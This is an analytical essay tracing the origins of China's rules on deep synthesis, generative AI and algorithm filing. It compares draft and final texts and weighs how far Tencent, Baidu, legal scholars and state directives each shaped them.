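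Tencent runs WeChat, a film studio, streaming services and some of the world's most successful online games, so it had much to lose from a strict law on AI-made media. In May 2020 its think tank, Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院), published a report on AI-generated content that called 2020 the first year of "deep synthesis" as a business. 汉坤 (2022), a note by the law firm Han Kun on the CAC's draft, cites the report and names Cao Jianfeng as the report's author.

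According to Sheehan, the report called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for AI-generated content in general, because the term stigmatised a technology with uses in entertainment, education and health care. It acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and surveyed American and European bills on deepfakes as well as China's own rules. But it denied that the technology would destroy truth in society, and it asked governments to be tolerant and prudent. Tencent repeated the request that July in a white paper on AI, which urged regulators to "be prudent", as Hao (2020) reported in *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*.

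The institute also applied its preferred term to existing law. In the title of *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典,一文解读趋势、前景与治理* (腾讯研究院, July 2020), it said that "AI deep synthesis" had entered the Civil Code for the first time. Article 1019 of the Code instead uses "forge" (伪造), the same word that appears in the Chinese for "deepfake".

Sheehan found that "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the May report. The party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" in its December 2020 outline. In January 2022 the CAC published draft rules with "deep synthesis" in the title and no mention of "deepfake" in the articles. That word appeared only in the CAC's explanatory note, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reproduces in Chinese. The note cites the Central Committee's call to regulate deepfakes, and its next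 sentence refers to promoting the lawful, reasonable and effective use of deep synthesis.

Sheehan suggests that Tencent may have softened the rules by replacing a frightening word with a neutral one, but may also have widened them by accident. The report defended the technology by describing many harmless uses, and regulators, who had worried mainly about face-swapping, then covered those uses too, including written text and image enhancement. He acknowledges that regulators might have planned broad rules anyway.

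The wording of the draft supports that last possibility. It defines deep synthesis as the use of "generating and synthesising algorithms" (生成合成类算法), with deep learning and virtual reality as the main examples. That phrase is also the first category in the algorithm recommendation provisions, which the CAC had drafted by August 2021, and the two examples come from the 2019 audio and video rules. The CAC had therefore decided to regulate generated content in general five months before it published the deep synthesis draft. Its officials could have read Tencent's report by then, so the report could still have influenced the scope, but they had a precedent of their own. The softening is easier to see in the title than in the duties, which were stricter than those of 2019.

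Nobody outside the process knows how the term "deep synthesis" reached the drafters. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from policy papers. Companies did have access. In January 2020, the industry committee that the CAC had assigned to work on deepfakes asked firms to describe their software for making or detecting them and to make any recommendations. According to the CAC's note, officials also visited companies while preparing the draft. The term was still unfamiliar to the public in December 2022, when the state newspaper China Daily said it might sound "too professional" and explained it with examples such as face animation.

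### What had the journals proposed?

The term "deep synthesis" is unlikely to have come from law journals, because scholars generally kept the older term, 深度伪造 ("deepfake"). Li, Bhattacherjee and colleagues at the University of Kent surveyed Chinese deepfake research in *DDD (Digital Data Deception) Technology Watch Newsletter* (2021). They described 深度伪造 as well established and mentioned "deep synthesis" only as a term that engineers might prefer in order to avoid a negative word. Their searches would have missed articles that used other terms, so the survey cannot show how common "deep synthesis" was. But Liu Guozhu still used "deepfakes" in a 2022 article on national security in an international relations journal, and the older term also appears in the title of *数字时代“深度伪造”技术研究* (2022), in Beihang University's social-science journal.

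Legal scholars had started writing about deepfakes early enough to influence the draft. Wang Lusheng's article on "integrated regulation" of deepfakes appeared in the law journal 东方法学 in late 2019, more than two years before the CAC published the draft. In 2020 Miao Zhongming and colleagues used deepfakes as their example of how a disruptive technology can go wrong and how to respond. Li and colleagues describe a survey by Li Xurong and other computer scientists that recommended legislation on deepfakes and training for journalists.

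Proposals this general are hard to match with a clause. The Beihang article, for instance, calls for technology to counter technology, better rules and joint governance, which almost any regulation would satisfy. The closest match is 刘 (2023), *AI换脸技术的应用风险及法律规制*, which proposes that people who make face-swaps label them, that the people shown be informed and give consent, and that platforms review content more strictly. Each of these proposals has a counterpart in the CAC's January 2022 draft. Liu Wentao writes that China had no systematic regime for face-swapping, so he may have finished the article before the rules appeared, but it was published too late to be their source.

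The best evidence that academics took part is the CAC's own note, in which the agency said it held a series of seminars where technical and legal experts from research institutes and universities discussed the draft's structure, main mechanisms and specific content. Official confirmation that scholars saw the substance of a rule before the public did is rarely this direct. But the agency did not name the experts or credit any idea to anyone, and it said that officials also studied how other countries regulated the technology. In June 2019, for example, members of the US Congress had introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, a bill that would have required watermarks and disclosures. A scholar at one of the seminars could have proposed labels, but so could an official who had read the American bill or the CAC's 2019 rules.

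### Consent and technical supporters

Under Article 14 of the final rules, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), a service that lets people edit faces or voices must remind its users to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's "separate consent" (单独同意). The Personal Information Protection Law already required separate consent for the use of sensitive personal information, including biometric data, so it is a much more likely source than any scholarly article. The draft had applied the duty only to "significant" editing and allowed for exceptions in other laws. The final text dropped both limits.

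Article 14 only requires a service to remind users to get consent, so The Diplomat (2023) overstated the rules when it described them as banning deepfakes made without consent. A face-swap app can comply with a pop-up window, and the person whose face appears in the video may never hear of it. That person's real protection is still the Civil Code, under which they have to find whoever made the video and sue.

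A technical supporter is a company that supplies the technology behind someone else's service, such as a face-swap model that an app builds on. The January 2022 draft counted these companies as service providers, so they would have faced every duty, including checking users' identities. The final rules put them in a separate category. They must protect training data, issue the consent reminder, review their algorithms, assess the security of tools that edit faces and voices, and complete the filing procedure. The service that deals with the public handles the labels and identity checks. This division is sensible because a supplier often never sees the finished video. Technology companies had the most to gain from the change, but the CAC has not explained it, and no known journal article proposed it.

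Other late changes seem to have come from government departments. The final text bans using deep synthesis to damage the "national image" (国家形象), a phrase missing from the draft, and requires providers to have systems against telecoms fraud. China had passed a law against telecoms fraud in September 2022, and the Ministry of Public Security, which fights such fraud, co-signed the rules.

### Reactions to the rules

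Critics abroad focused on political control. Tech Monitor warned in January 2023 that a more sophisticated picture of the "honey-loving bear" could now lead to prison. The bear is Winnie-the-Pooh, whom Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi Jinping. Tech Monitor called the rules a new war on content that Beijing considers a threat to its legitimacy. The warning about prison is overstated, since the rules create no new crime and refer offenders to existing criminal law. But the wider criticism is fair, because the ban on harming the national image has nothing to do with deceiving viewers, and an obvious cartoon could break it.

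Others focused more on the labels. The expert Mollman (2023) interviewed for *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled* thought everyone could learn from what happened next in China. The Diplomat called the rules far more comprehensive than Western laws on the subject and noted their stated purpose of preserving social stability.

Chinese commentary was favourable. He Ran wrote in the overseas edition of the People's Daily that January that China was at the global forefront in regulating deep synthesis, according to a footnote in *深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代* (2025), an article from Peking University's journal of international politics. *Deep synthesis must be kept in check to prevent its misuse* (Shuai, 2023) treats deepfakes as one controversial application of a useful technology. Tencent had wanted this distinction, and it has since appeared in scholarship. Ma Lixia, Gao Gege, Wei Yunjie and colleagues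 (2024) define deepfakes as the "destructive application" of deep synthesis. They also rate the social risk of deepfakes in China as "medium-high", and one reason they give is incomplete legal supervision, although the rules had been in effect for more than a year. Their co-authors include a He Ran of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is probably the same person who wrote in the People's Daily.

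### Labels from 2019 to 2026

| Text | What needs a label | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video rules (in force January 2020) | Unreal audio or video made with deep learning, virtual reality or similar | Services and their users |
| Deep synthesis draft (January 2022) | All output of five listed kinds of service, such as synthetic voices and face replacement | The service, which must also stop unlabelled items from spreading |
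| Deep synthesis rules (in force January 2023) | A technical mark on everything; a conspicuous label only where the public could be misled | The service; nobody may remove or hide a label |
| Labelling measures (in force September 2025) | A visible label in the cases above, plus a hidden one in the file's data | Generating services, platforms that carry the content, and app stores |
| Draft on digital humans (April 2026) | The words "digital human" on screen throughout | Services, users and platforms |

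The CAC softened the deep synthesis rules most between the draft and final versions. The draft required a listed service to label its output conspicuously whether or not anyone could mistake it for real. The final Article 17 requires this only where the output "may cause confusion or misrecognition among the public", in the translation published by CYRILLA. A company therefore doesn't have to label an obvious cartoon, but it has to judge what would mislead people. The CAC also cut the duty to halt unlabelled content, although the algorithm recommendation provisions already required recommendation services to label synthetic items before passing them on. It removed the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan too, leaving punishment to existing laws.

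The CAC (国家网信办) and three other agencies signed the labelling measures in March 2025, which supplied much of the missing detail. The CAC distinguishes visible labels, which a user can plainly see or hear, from hidden ones, which a service writes into the file. According to the lawyers' overview by 解, 任 and 周, the hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a number for the item, and app stores must check whether an app generates content and has the labels ready.

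Platforms that carry other people's posts have to look for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares the content synthetic, they say that it may be AI-generated. If they only detect signs of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content. The scheme depends on the generating service having labelled the file, so it works better on companies that obey the rules than on fraudsters who run their own software. A user can ask for output without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

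China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified during the year, driven by the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. The April 2026 draft on digital humans, such as AI presenters that sell goods in live broadcasts, would require services to delete a digital double when the real person withdraws consent. This goes well beyond the reminder in the 2022 rules.

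Labels do little for people whose faces have already been used without their consent. Sun Hui (2025), in *深度伪造商业应用软件的权利侵害及制度因应*, studied 41 court judgments on commercial deepfake apps and found that courts had struggled to curb infringement, partly because civil liability was too light to deter it. In September 2026, two Fudan University researchers still described the risks as escalating in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

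## What did scholars change in the generative AI measures?

The CAC softened the generative AI measures more than either of its earlier algorithm rules. It published a strict draft on 11 April 2023, companies and scholars argued about it for a month, and seven agencies signed a milder text in July. Critics had the most success with technical objections, especially to the requirement that a chatbot's answers be true. Several law professors were more concerned with who should be responsible for what a model produces, but the CAC conceded very little on that.

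### The April and July texts

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft into English within DigiChina's series and drew attention to its "novel rules" on training data and accuracy. Cai Peng (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, set the Chinese draft beside the final text for the law firm Zhong Lun. These are the main differences:

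| Subject | Draft of 11 April | Text signed on 10 July |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Provider takes effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Provider takes effective measures to improve it in these respects (Art. 7) |
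| Liability | Provider is responsible as producer of the generated content (Art. 5) | Provider is responsible, "according to law", as a producer of online content (Art. 9) |
| Faulty output | Filter it and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur (Art. 15) | Stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Disclosure to regulators | Information that could affect users' trust or choices, including data sources and basic algorithms (Art. 17) | Explanation of data, labelling rules and algorithms during inspections; inspectors must keep secrets (Art. 19) |
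| Penalties where no other law applies | Warning; then suspension or termination, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warning; then suspension (Art. 21) |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China (Art. 2) | Services to the public in China; research and internal use are exempt (Art. 2) |
| Style of supervision | No general principle | "Inclusive and prudent", with different rules for different classes and grades of service (Art. 3) |

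The accuracy clause mattered most to chatbot providers. A large language model writes by predicting likely text, and it sometimes states falsehoods fluently, a fault known as hallucination. Under the draft, a provider whose model invented a court case would have broken the rule however hard it had tried to prevent this. Under the July text, the provider has to show that it made a proper effort. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study for a Japanese government research institute, concludes that the measures now allow some hallucination, whereas the draft, read strictly, would have allowed none.

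The CAC replaced the duty to guarantee data quality with a similar duty to make an effort. Sheehan had thought the original standard might be impossible to meet for models trained on text from millions of websites. Article 7 is still binding and requires lawful data and, in most cases, consent for the use of personal information, so Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, goes too far in saying that the data clauses turned from obligations into guidelines. The CAC also added a condition that a provider's foundation model (the large general model that companies build products on) must come from a lawful source. Pi notes that this left the position of models trained abroad, such as Meta's LLaMA, unclear.

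The three-month retraining deadline also disappeared. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* lists it among the burdens the CAC lightened, because frequent fine-tuning costs money. The draft's deadline applied to any output that did not meet the measures, including honest mistakes, while the new clause, Article 14, applies only to illegal content. But providers now have to report that content to the authorities, which the draft did not require.

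The exemption for research changed less than it seems to. In their commentary for the law firm Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 credit public comments for it and say that it also reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work. Yet the April draft already applied only to those who served the public in China, so it arguably didn't cover a laboratory that kept its model to itself. The exemption did remove a reasonable doubt, since the draft mentioned research and development in the same sentence and set rules for training. The CAC narrowed the filing duty more substantially. The draft applied it to every generative AI service offered to the public, and the final text limits it to those that can sway public opinion. Kawashima treats the filing article as unchanged.

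### Where the CAC held firm

The draft and final measures treat liability similarly. The draft made the provider responsible as the producer of whatever its product generated, including companies that offered a model to others through a programming interface. Article 9 of the final text makes the provider responsible as a producer of online information content and adds the words "according to law". The category comes from the CAC's 2019 content rules, where it means anyone who makes or publishes something online. Kawashima reads the clause as confirming that those rules apply to chatbots. A company is therefore responsible to the regulator for text its model generates from a user's prompt, much as if the company had written it, even if no employee saw it.

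The final text also has only one kind of provider. The deep synthesis rules, signed less than eight months earlier, had separated the service that deals with the public from the technical supporter that supplies its model. Pi points out that the final text drops this distinction. Under Article 4, a small firm that builds an app on someone else's model must prevent discrimination during algorithm design and the choice of training data, although it took no part in either and cannot inspect them. Pi fears that small firms will bear the burden while the owners of the large models, who have the data and computing power, escape it. Pi prefers the approach in amendments to the EU's AI Act that put duties directly on the makers of foundation models.

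Other clauses grew stricter between April and July. The CAC added quality checks on data labelling and a ban on content that damages the "national image", a phrase it had also added late to the deep synthesis rules. Under the new Article 20, it can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law. It kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values" but dropped the ban on content that "may" disturb the economic or social order. Kawashima thinks this made the rule more predictable, because the final text ties the list of banned content to what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit.

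Users lost some protections in the process:

- The draft required safeguards against any user's excessive reliance on generated content or addiction to it. The final text requires them only for minors.
- The draft told providers not to profile users from what they typed, unless another law allowed it. The final text has no such ban, although it widens the draft's duty to handle requests to correct or delete personal information, so that people can also ask to see and copy it.
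- A separate article in the draft forbade discriminatory output based on a user's race, nationality or sex. The CAC deleted it and kept only the general duty to prevent discrimination, from whose list of grounds it dropped race and to which it added health.

In 2021 the CAC had likewise removed a ban on discriminatory user tags from its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. The regulator had thus twice in two years published language close to the legal scholars' and then removed some of it.

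There was a serious case for the stricter text. In May 2023, a Carnegie Endowment commentary described the draft as strongly in favour of protecting society, and the government, from AI systems and technology companies. If a company cannot vouch for a product that gives medical or legal advice to millions of people, it is fair to ask why it should release the product. But a rule that every provider breaks every day gives the regulator a reason to punish whomever it likes. Kawashima similarly argues that the draft left room for discretionary control over any generative AI service, foreign or Chinese, whatever data its developers had used. The Carnegie commentary also noted that the draft did not discuss the government's own use of AI, and the final text doesn't either.

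### What did the law journals ask for?

Chinese law journals published many articles on ChatGPT in 2023. Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian (2025), in *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*, recall that industry and academia debated the draft widely and proposed ways to regulate the technology. They do not match any proposal with a clause, and the timing makes this hard to do. According to the order that opens the official text, a CAC executive meeting approved the measures on 23 May, thirteen days after public comments closed. Most of the leading law journals appear every two months, so issue 3 came out around May and issue 4 around July.

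Zhang Linghan, who wrote the 2019 article on algorithmic power, published an article in the third 2023 issue of 法律科学 on how the governance of deep synthesis should change in response to ChatGPT. Another, in that year's fourth issue of 现代法学, proposed separate rules for foundation models, for specialised models adapted to a field such as medicine, and for services that reach the public. The CAC did not adopt this layered approach. Article 7 uses the term "foundation model", and Articles 3 and 16 provide for supervision by class and grade, but the duties all fall on a single "provider". Officials may have heard the argument privately, given Zhang's advisory work. If so, they were either not persuaded or preferred to leave it for later.

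Zhang Xin, who had written on trust in algorithms in 2019, argued in the third issue of 现代法学 for "governance-style regulation" (治理型监管), in which authorities share power with other bodies, combine several kinds of regulatory tool and keep their measures compatible. Parts of the July text resemble this. Article 5 encourages cooperation among companies, universities and industry bodies, and Article 16 divides supervision among eight kinds of government department. However, these features are common in Chinese regulation, and an agency that needed six others to co-sign had to mention their powers whatever scholars recommended.

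Liu Yanhong's article on the three security risks of generative AI, with ChatGPT as the example, appeared in the fourth issue of 东方法学, and Xu Wei's article on the legal status and liability of service providers appeared in the fourth issue of 法律科学. Both came out around the time the seven agencies signed the measures, too late to affect a text the CAC had approved in May unless officials had seen the manuscripts. Bi Wenxuan's article on the difficulty of regulating these risks, in the third issue of 比较法研究, was early enough to be in print during the revision, but like most articles in a May issue, it was probably written before the draft existed. These dates don't rule out advice given by other routes, but they do mean that a reader can't treat the articles as the comments that produced the July text.

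The question of liability stayed open. Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian cite articles from 2024 and 2025 in which scholars were still trying to define the provider's legal nature in private law, the limits of its liability for harm, and how both should fit the chain of companies behind a model. This suggests that scholars had not settled the matter with the drafters in spring 2023.

Scholarship is also hard to separate from lobbying in this literature. Cao Jianfeng, who wrote Tencent's 2020 report on deep synthesis, published an article on governing ChatGPT-like systems in a Shanghai law journal in 2023. A standard citation to that article does not show his work for Tencent.

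### Baidu's objection at a law conference

The clearest objections on record came from a company and the industry ministry's research institute, at an academic conference on regulating generative AI algorithms. Renmin University in Beijing held the conference about two weeks after the draft appeared, and its institute for the future of the rule of law published a summary on 29 April. Kawashima reports what two of the speakers said.

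Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, argued that a duty of accuracy conflicted with the way generative AI works. Wu said that at this early stage regulators should stop pursuing accurate content and focus on illegal uses. For the same reason, Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, criticised the blanket demand for truthful training data and output.

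Cheng's and Wu's complaints match the July text better than any law article does. The CAC dropped both absolute standards that Cheng had criticised. It also adopted something close to the alternative Wu wanted. Article 14 directs providers to deal with illegal content and with users who break the law, whereas the draft had covered output that was merely wrong and conduct that was merely unethical. This meets the test of timing, since both spoke before the CAC revised its draft, and partly meets the test of structure. It does not prove that anyone at the CAC acted on what they said at the conference. Every company with a chatbot had the same objection and could raise it with officials directly, as could Cheng, whose institute had led the CAC's earlier committee on AI and online content.

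A law school conference could still have helped. It let a Baidu executive call a party regulator's draft unworkable in the language of legal scholarship, and a published summary gave other officials something to cite. This contribution is modest and hard to measure. In a paper published on 10 July 2023, the day the agencies signed the final text, Sheehan said the third paper in his series would cover how public workshops, academic writing and corporate lobbying affected the draft. But his 2024 paper dealt mainly with the two earlier rules.

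### Why did the CAC give way?

Kawashima, a law professor at Kobe University, attributes the softening to a contest within the party and government between officials responsible for public opinion and security, who want control, and others who put growth and technology first. Kawashima had already used this model to explain China's treatment of its internet platforms. Until 2020 the supporters of innovation were stronger, and the platforms faced almost no antitrust enforcement. From the end of that year the advocates of control prevailed, and regulators acted against Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. By spring 2022, with share prices down and strict Covid policy damaging the economy, leaders announced a return to normal supervision. The CAC's strict draft of April 2023 therefore went against the general direction of policy.

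Kawashima's grounds for this reading vary in strength. Kawashima argues that AI companies and other departments probably objected strongly, and the conference speeches are direct evidence of this. Kawashima also infers from the milder clauses that supporters of AI development within the state must have pushed back, but this is close to circular, since the pushback is supposed to explain those clauses. Finally, Kawashima suggests that the armed forces may have sided with innovation because AI has military uses. This is possible for AI policy as a whole, but nothing connects the military with these measures, which regulate services to the public.

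Which ministries signed the generative AI measures is better evidence than how many did, since other ministries had joined late on all three rules. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology had signed neither of the earlier rules. When they signed the generative AI measures, the text gained two articles on encouraging innovation, sharing computing power and opening public data for training. It also gained the Science and Technology Progress Law as a legal basis, which the April draft had not mentioned. Similarly, the market regulator's joining in 2021 had coincided with the addition of wording from competition law.

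The most important event in the period was probably a meeting on the economy held on 28 April by the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group. The official report said that China should value the development of general-purpose AI, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Kawashima observes that development and innovation came before risk. In its published answers to reporters in July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) quoted this instruction in full as its first reason for making the measures. The Politburo met seventeen days after the draft came out, so the instruction can explain why the CAC changed course but not why it began work.

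Chinese agencies routinely credit Xi Jinping's instructions first, whatever their actual reasons, so the answer to reporters is weaker evidence than what the drafters of the courier clause provided. But the timing supports it here, because the statement came in the six weeks between the draft's publication and its approval. Once its superiors had asked for more AI, the CAC could not easily have kept a rule that no Chinese chatbot could satisfy. The same answers to reporters do not attribute any change to scholars or companies.

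The phrase "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) came even more clearly from the state. Kawashima traces it to the government's lenient policy towards platforms before 2020, and a State Council regulation on the business environment applied it to new technologies and industries from January 2020. A few months later, Tencent's think tank asked for tolerance and prudence towards deep synthesis. Scholars who recommended such supervision for generative AI in 2023 were repeating established policy, so the CAC did not need to take the phrase from them.

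The China Project thought the softer language was probably the result of consultation with industry, and The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that some influential Chinese technology companies have changed policies at the draft stage. Neither identifies a company that changed this rule. The CAC did not publish the comments it received, so Wu's speech remains the best evidence of what the industry wanted.

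The companies' arguments were also well timed. Kawashima cites press reports from February 2023 that officials had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group to stop offering access to ChatGPT through their platforms. If the CAC had then set a standard that domestic models could not meet either, Chinese users would have had no lawful chatbot. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that the balance between control and growth has repeatedly shifted with how China sees its technological and economic position. In spring 2023, the country was recovering from Covid more slowly than its leaders had hoped, and it was behind in generative AI.

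Kawashima doubts that the CAC wrote the draft in a hurry after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The draft's separate provisions on pre-training, later optimisation and data labelling suggest that the CAC had carefully studied how developers build these systems. The draft also supported domestic technology. On this view, the CAC wanted Chinese generative AI from the start, as long as it could control every answer, and the July text limited that control to illegal answers.

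Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian complain that the measures do not divide responsibilities among the many departments involved, so all of them may rush to handle easy problems and hesitate over hard ones. Two years after the CAC removed the clauses that companies found most rigid, they still list excessive rigidity and rules that are difficult to carry out as weaknesses of the Chinese approach.

The dispute over training data has since resumed over AI companions. A Chinese draft on these products required developers to use training data that reflects "core socialist values". ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* predicted that later versions would weaken this requirement because officials would find it very difficult to check, and cited the softened data clause of 2023 as precedent.

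## Where did algorithm filing come from, and how does it work?

The CAC took most of its algorithm filing procedure from its January 2019 rule for blockchain services. Scholars had proposed algorithm registers before the August 2021 draft, but their proposals can explain only a few features that the blockchain rule lacked. In 2023 the CAC added a second procedure for generative AI, under which a product cannot be released until officials are satisfied with it. Chinese lawyers still disagree about what kind of legal act a filing is.

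### From websites to blockchains

Sheehan notes that Chinese authorities use filing to keep track of construction projects, books and the colours of cars. In *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (2023), Wang Youhai, a doctoral student at the China University of Political Science and Law, counts about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations that involve filing.

China's first internet filing rules covered websites. The State Council's 2000 Measures on Internet Information Services required commercial sites to get a licence and other sites to file. The information industry ministry's 2005 rules for non-commercial sites, *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法*, bar anyone from running such a site without filing it. Filing could therefore be a precondition for operating long before anyone proposed it for algorithms. But the ministry's requirement rested on a State Council regulation, and the CAC had no equivalent for algorithms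 in 2021.

The CAC began its own filing system with blockchains, which are shared digital records that are hard to alter. According to DigiChina, it published draft rules in October 2018 and the final version in January 2019. The text by 国家网信办 (2019), *区块链信息服务管理规定*, has a filing procedure that the algorithm recommendation provisions follow almost clause by clause:

| | Blockchain rules (2019) | Algorithm recommendation provisions (2021) |
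|---|---|---|
| When to file | Within ten working days of starting the service (Art. 11) | The same, for services that meet the public-opinion test (Art. 24) |
| What to file | Provider's name, category and form of service, field of application, server address | Provider's name, form of service, field of application, type of algorithm, self-assessment report, content for publication |
| Changes | Within five working days | Within ten working days |
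| End of service | At least thirty working days beforehand | Within twenty working days afterwards |
| Authority's reply | Twenty working days; a number if the papers are complete, reasons if not (Art. 12) | Thirty working days; otherwise the same (Art. 25) |
| Display to users | Filing number (Art. 13) | Filing number and a link to the published information (Art. 26) |
| Regular checks of filed information | Yes (Art. 14) | None, only general inspections (Art. 28) |
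| Highest fine for not filing | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

Much of the Chinese wording is identical, including the sentence on complete papers. The duty, the trigger and the order of steps are the same, which is the kind of match that the test of wording requires. The blockchain system also stayed in use. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the CAC published its 23rd batch of blockchain filings on 12 May 2026.

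The test for who must file is older still and came from the control of news. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) traces the CAC's security assessments to October 2017, when the regulator told online news services to assess any new function with "news public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity". In November 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security dropped the word "news" and extended the duty to other internet services. The 2021 provisions adopted this test.

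Two items on the 2021 list, the self-assessment report and the content for publication, have no counterpart in the blockchain rules. Sheehan thinks the CAC probably modelled the report on the 2018 assessments. If outsiders contributed to the design of the filing, they most likely contributed to the content for publication, which is the description that a company writes for the public.

### Who proposed a register of algorithms?

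The earliest public call for an algorithm register that Sheehan found came from the legal academic Liu Deliang in 2016. He was speaking at a forum on the case of a student who had died after bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. Liu argued that the register should include Baidu's algorithms, because otherwise neither the public nor regulators could know whether the company had tampered with search results for money. In 2019 he told the newspaper Legal Daily that companies should have to disclose their algorithms to the public.

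The proposal came five years before the CAC's register, so it could have influenced it. But no drafter has credited the proposal, and a register is an obvious idea in a country that has hundreds of them. The CAC's version also serves Liu Deliang's purpose badly, because a general description of how a search engine ranks pages cannot show whether someone moved a paying hospital to the top. Even if the proposal did influence the CAC, it did so through a forum and the press rather than a law journal.

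The idea appeared in the journals later. Xu Feng's article on robo-advisers, which accepted filing as a substitute for disclosure, came out in November 2019, nine months after the blockchain system began running. Financial regulators had gone further in April 2018, when they told institutions that use AI to manage investments to report the model's main parameters and its logic for allocating assets. So Xu Feng was recommending filing in a field that already had a form of it.

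Other scholars wrote about filing before the draft, including Zhang Tao and Ma Haiqun in their 2021 proposal for intelligence work. Liu Tianlong (2025), a master's student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, cites a 2020 article by Sun Qingbai for the view that officials must accept a filing once the papers meet the requirements. Article 25 of the provisions contains this rule, but so did Article 12 of the blockchain rules. Two articles wholly about algorithm filing, one by Xu Ke and Liu Chang and one by Zhang Jiyu, came out in 2022 and 2023, so they could have influenced how officials ran the system but not its creation.

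There is better evidence that algorithm filing drew on a foreign example than that it drew on any of these articles. According to Sheehan, one expert pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms during the CAC's consultations on the algorithm recommendation provisions. The mayor had ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used to make decisions, with basic information on what each one was for, how it worked and what data it used. One entry describes a "growth model" for judging teachers, which compares pupils' results with a projection based on their earlier results, disability and economic disadvantage.

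New York's entries resemble the public part of China's filings, and the blockchain rules required nothing similar. But Sheehan offers the directory only as a possible inspiration, and Xu Feng had also asked for a plain description. New York's directory shows citizens which algorithms their government uses, while the Chinese registry covers companies and gives the state more information than it gives citizens.

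Liu Tianlong calls algorithm filing a Chinese innovation and applies to it Xu Ke's remark that nobody in the world had tried such a thing before. Requiring private companies nationwide to file their algorithms was new, but the CAC already had most of the procedure ready.

### Who must file, and what does a company submit?

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the Guangzhou city government's website, requires every business that uses recommendation algorithms to supply information to users to file. This overstates the duty because it omits the public-opinion test, though perhaps not by much in practice, since none of the three rules defines the test and officials read it broadly.

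Han Kun's lawyers use the definition in the 2018 assessment rules, which covers forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live broadcasting, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to act. In the firm's experience, a comment box may be enough to meet it. A trial version with many users may also count, and so may a customer-service bot sold only to businesses if those businesses let the public use it.

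A company files through the CAC's website in stages. Officials first have to accept its information about itself, and only then can it submit its algorithm and the product that uses it. The Guangzhou guide lists four main documents:

- a signed commitment;
- an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, including its staff and internal rules;
- the security self-assessment;
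- the text for publication.

In the self-assessment, the provider examines its algorithm's risks and describes its safeguards. The system's user manual does not show what the self-assessment report must contain, but Sheehan and Du found in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022) that it has headings for the algorithm's strategy, its risks and how to prevent them. They also found that a provider must name every dataset used to train the algorithm, give each one's source, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information.

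In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, a policy brief for a Tsinghua University research centre, Jia Kai, a public policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains that traditional regulation targets harmful results, while such assessments cover how a company builds and uses its system, so that regulators and companies can learn and the company can change course early. Jia compares three models. Environmental impact assessment involves the public and compares alternatives, but takes a lot of work. European data protection assessments rely on cooperation and need not be public, which raises the risk that companies capture their regulator. Canada has used a questionnaire of more than 80 questions since 2019 to sort government systems into four levels of risk, though a fixed list can miss new problems. The Chinese self-assessment is closest to the European model in being confidential, and it carries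 the same risk of capture.

Han Kun reported in 2023 that officials often asked for corrections, so the process usually took two to three months rather than the statutory thirty working days. After filing, a company must update its filing when the information changes and cancel it when the service ends. Under Article 33 of the provisions published by 国家网信办, the authorities can revoke a filing that a company obtained by hiding facts or supplying false material, and can fine the company in serious cases.

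### What does the CAC publish, and what does it keep?

The CAC publishes a short description of each algorithm but not the self-assessment or the list of datasets. The first descriptions appeared in August 2022 and were usually one page long, with six headings. Sheehan and Du use the social network Weibo's "hot search" list as an example. Its filing describes a score that adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by a coefficient for interaction. The description omits the size of the coefficient and any human intervention in the list, so readers learn little they could not have guessed.

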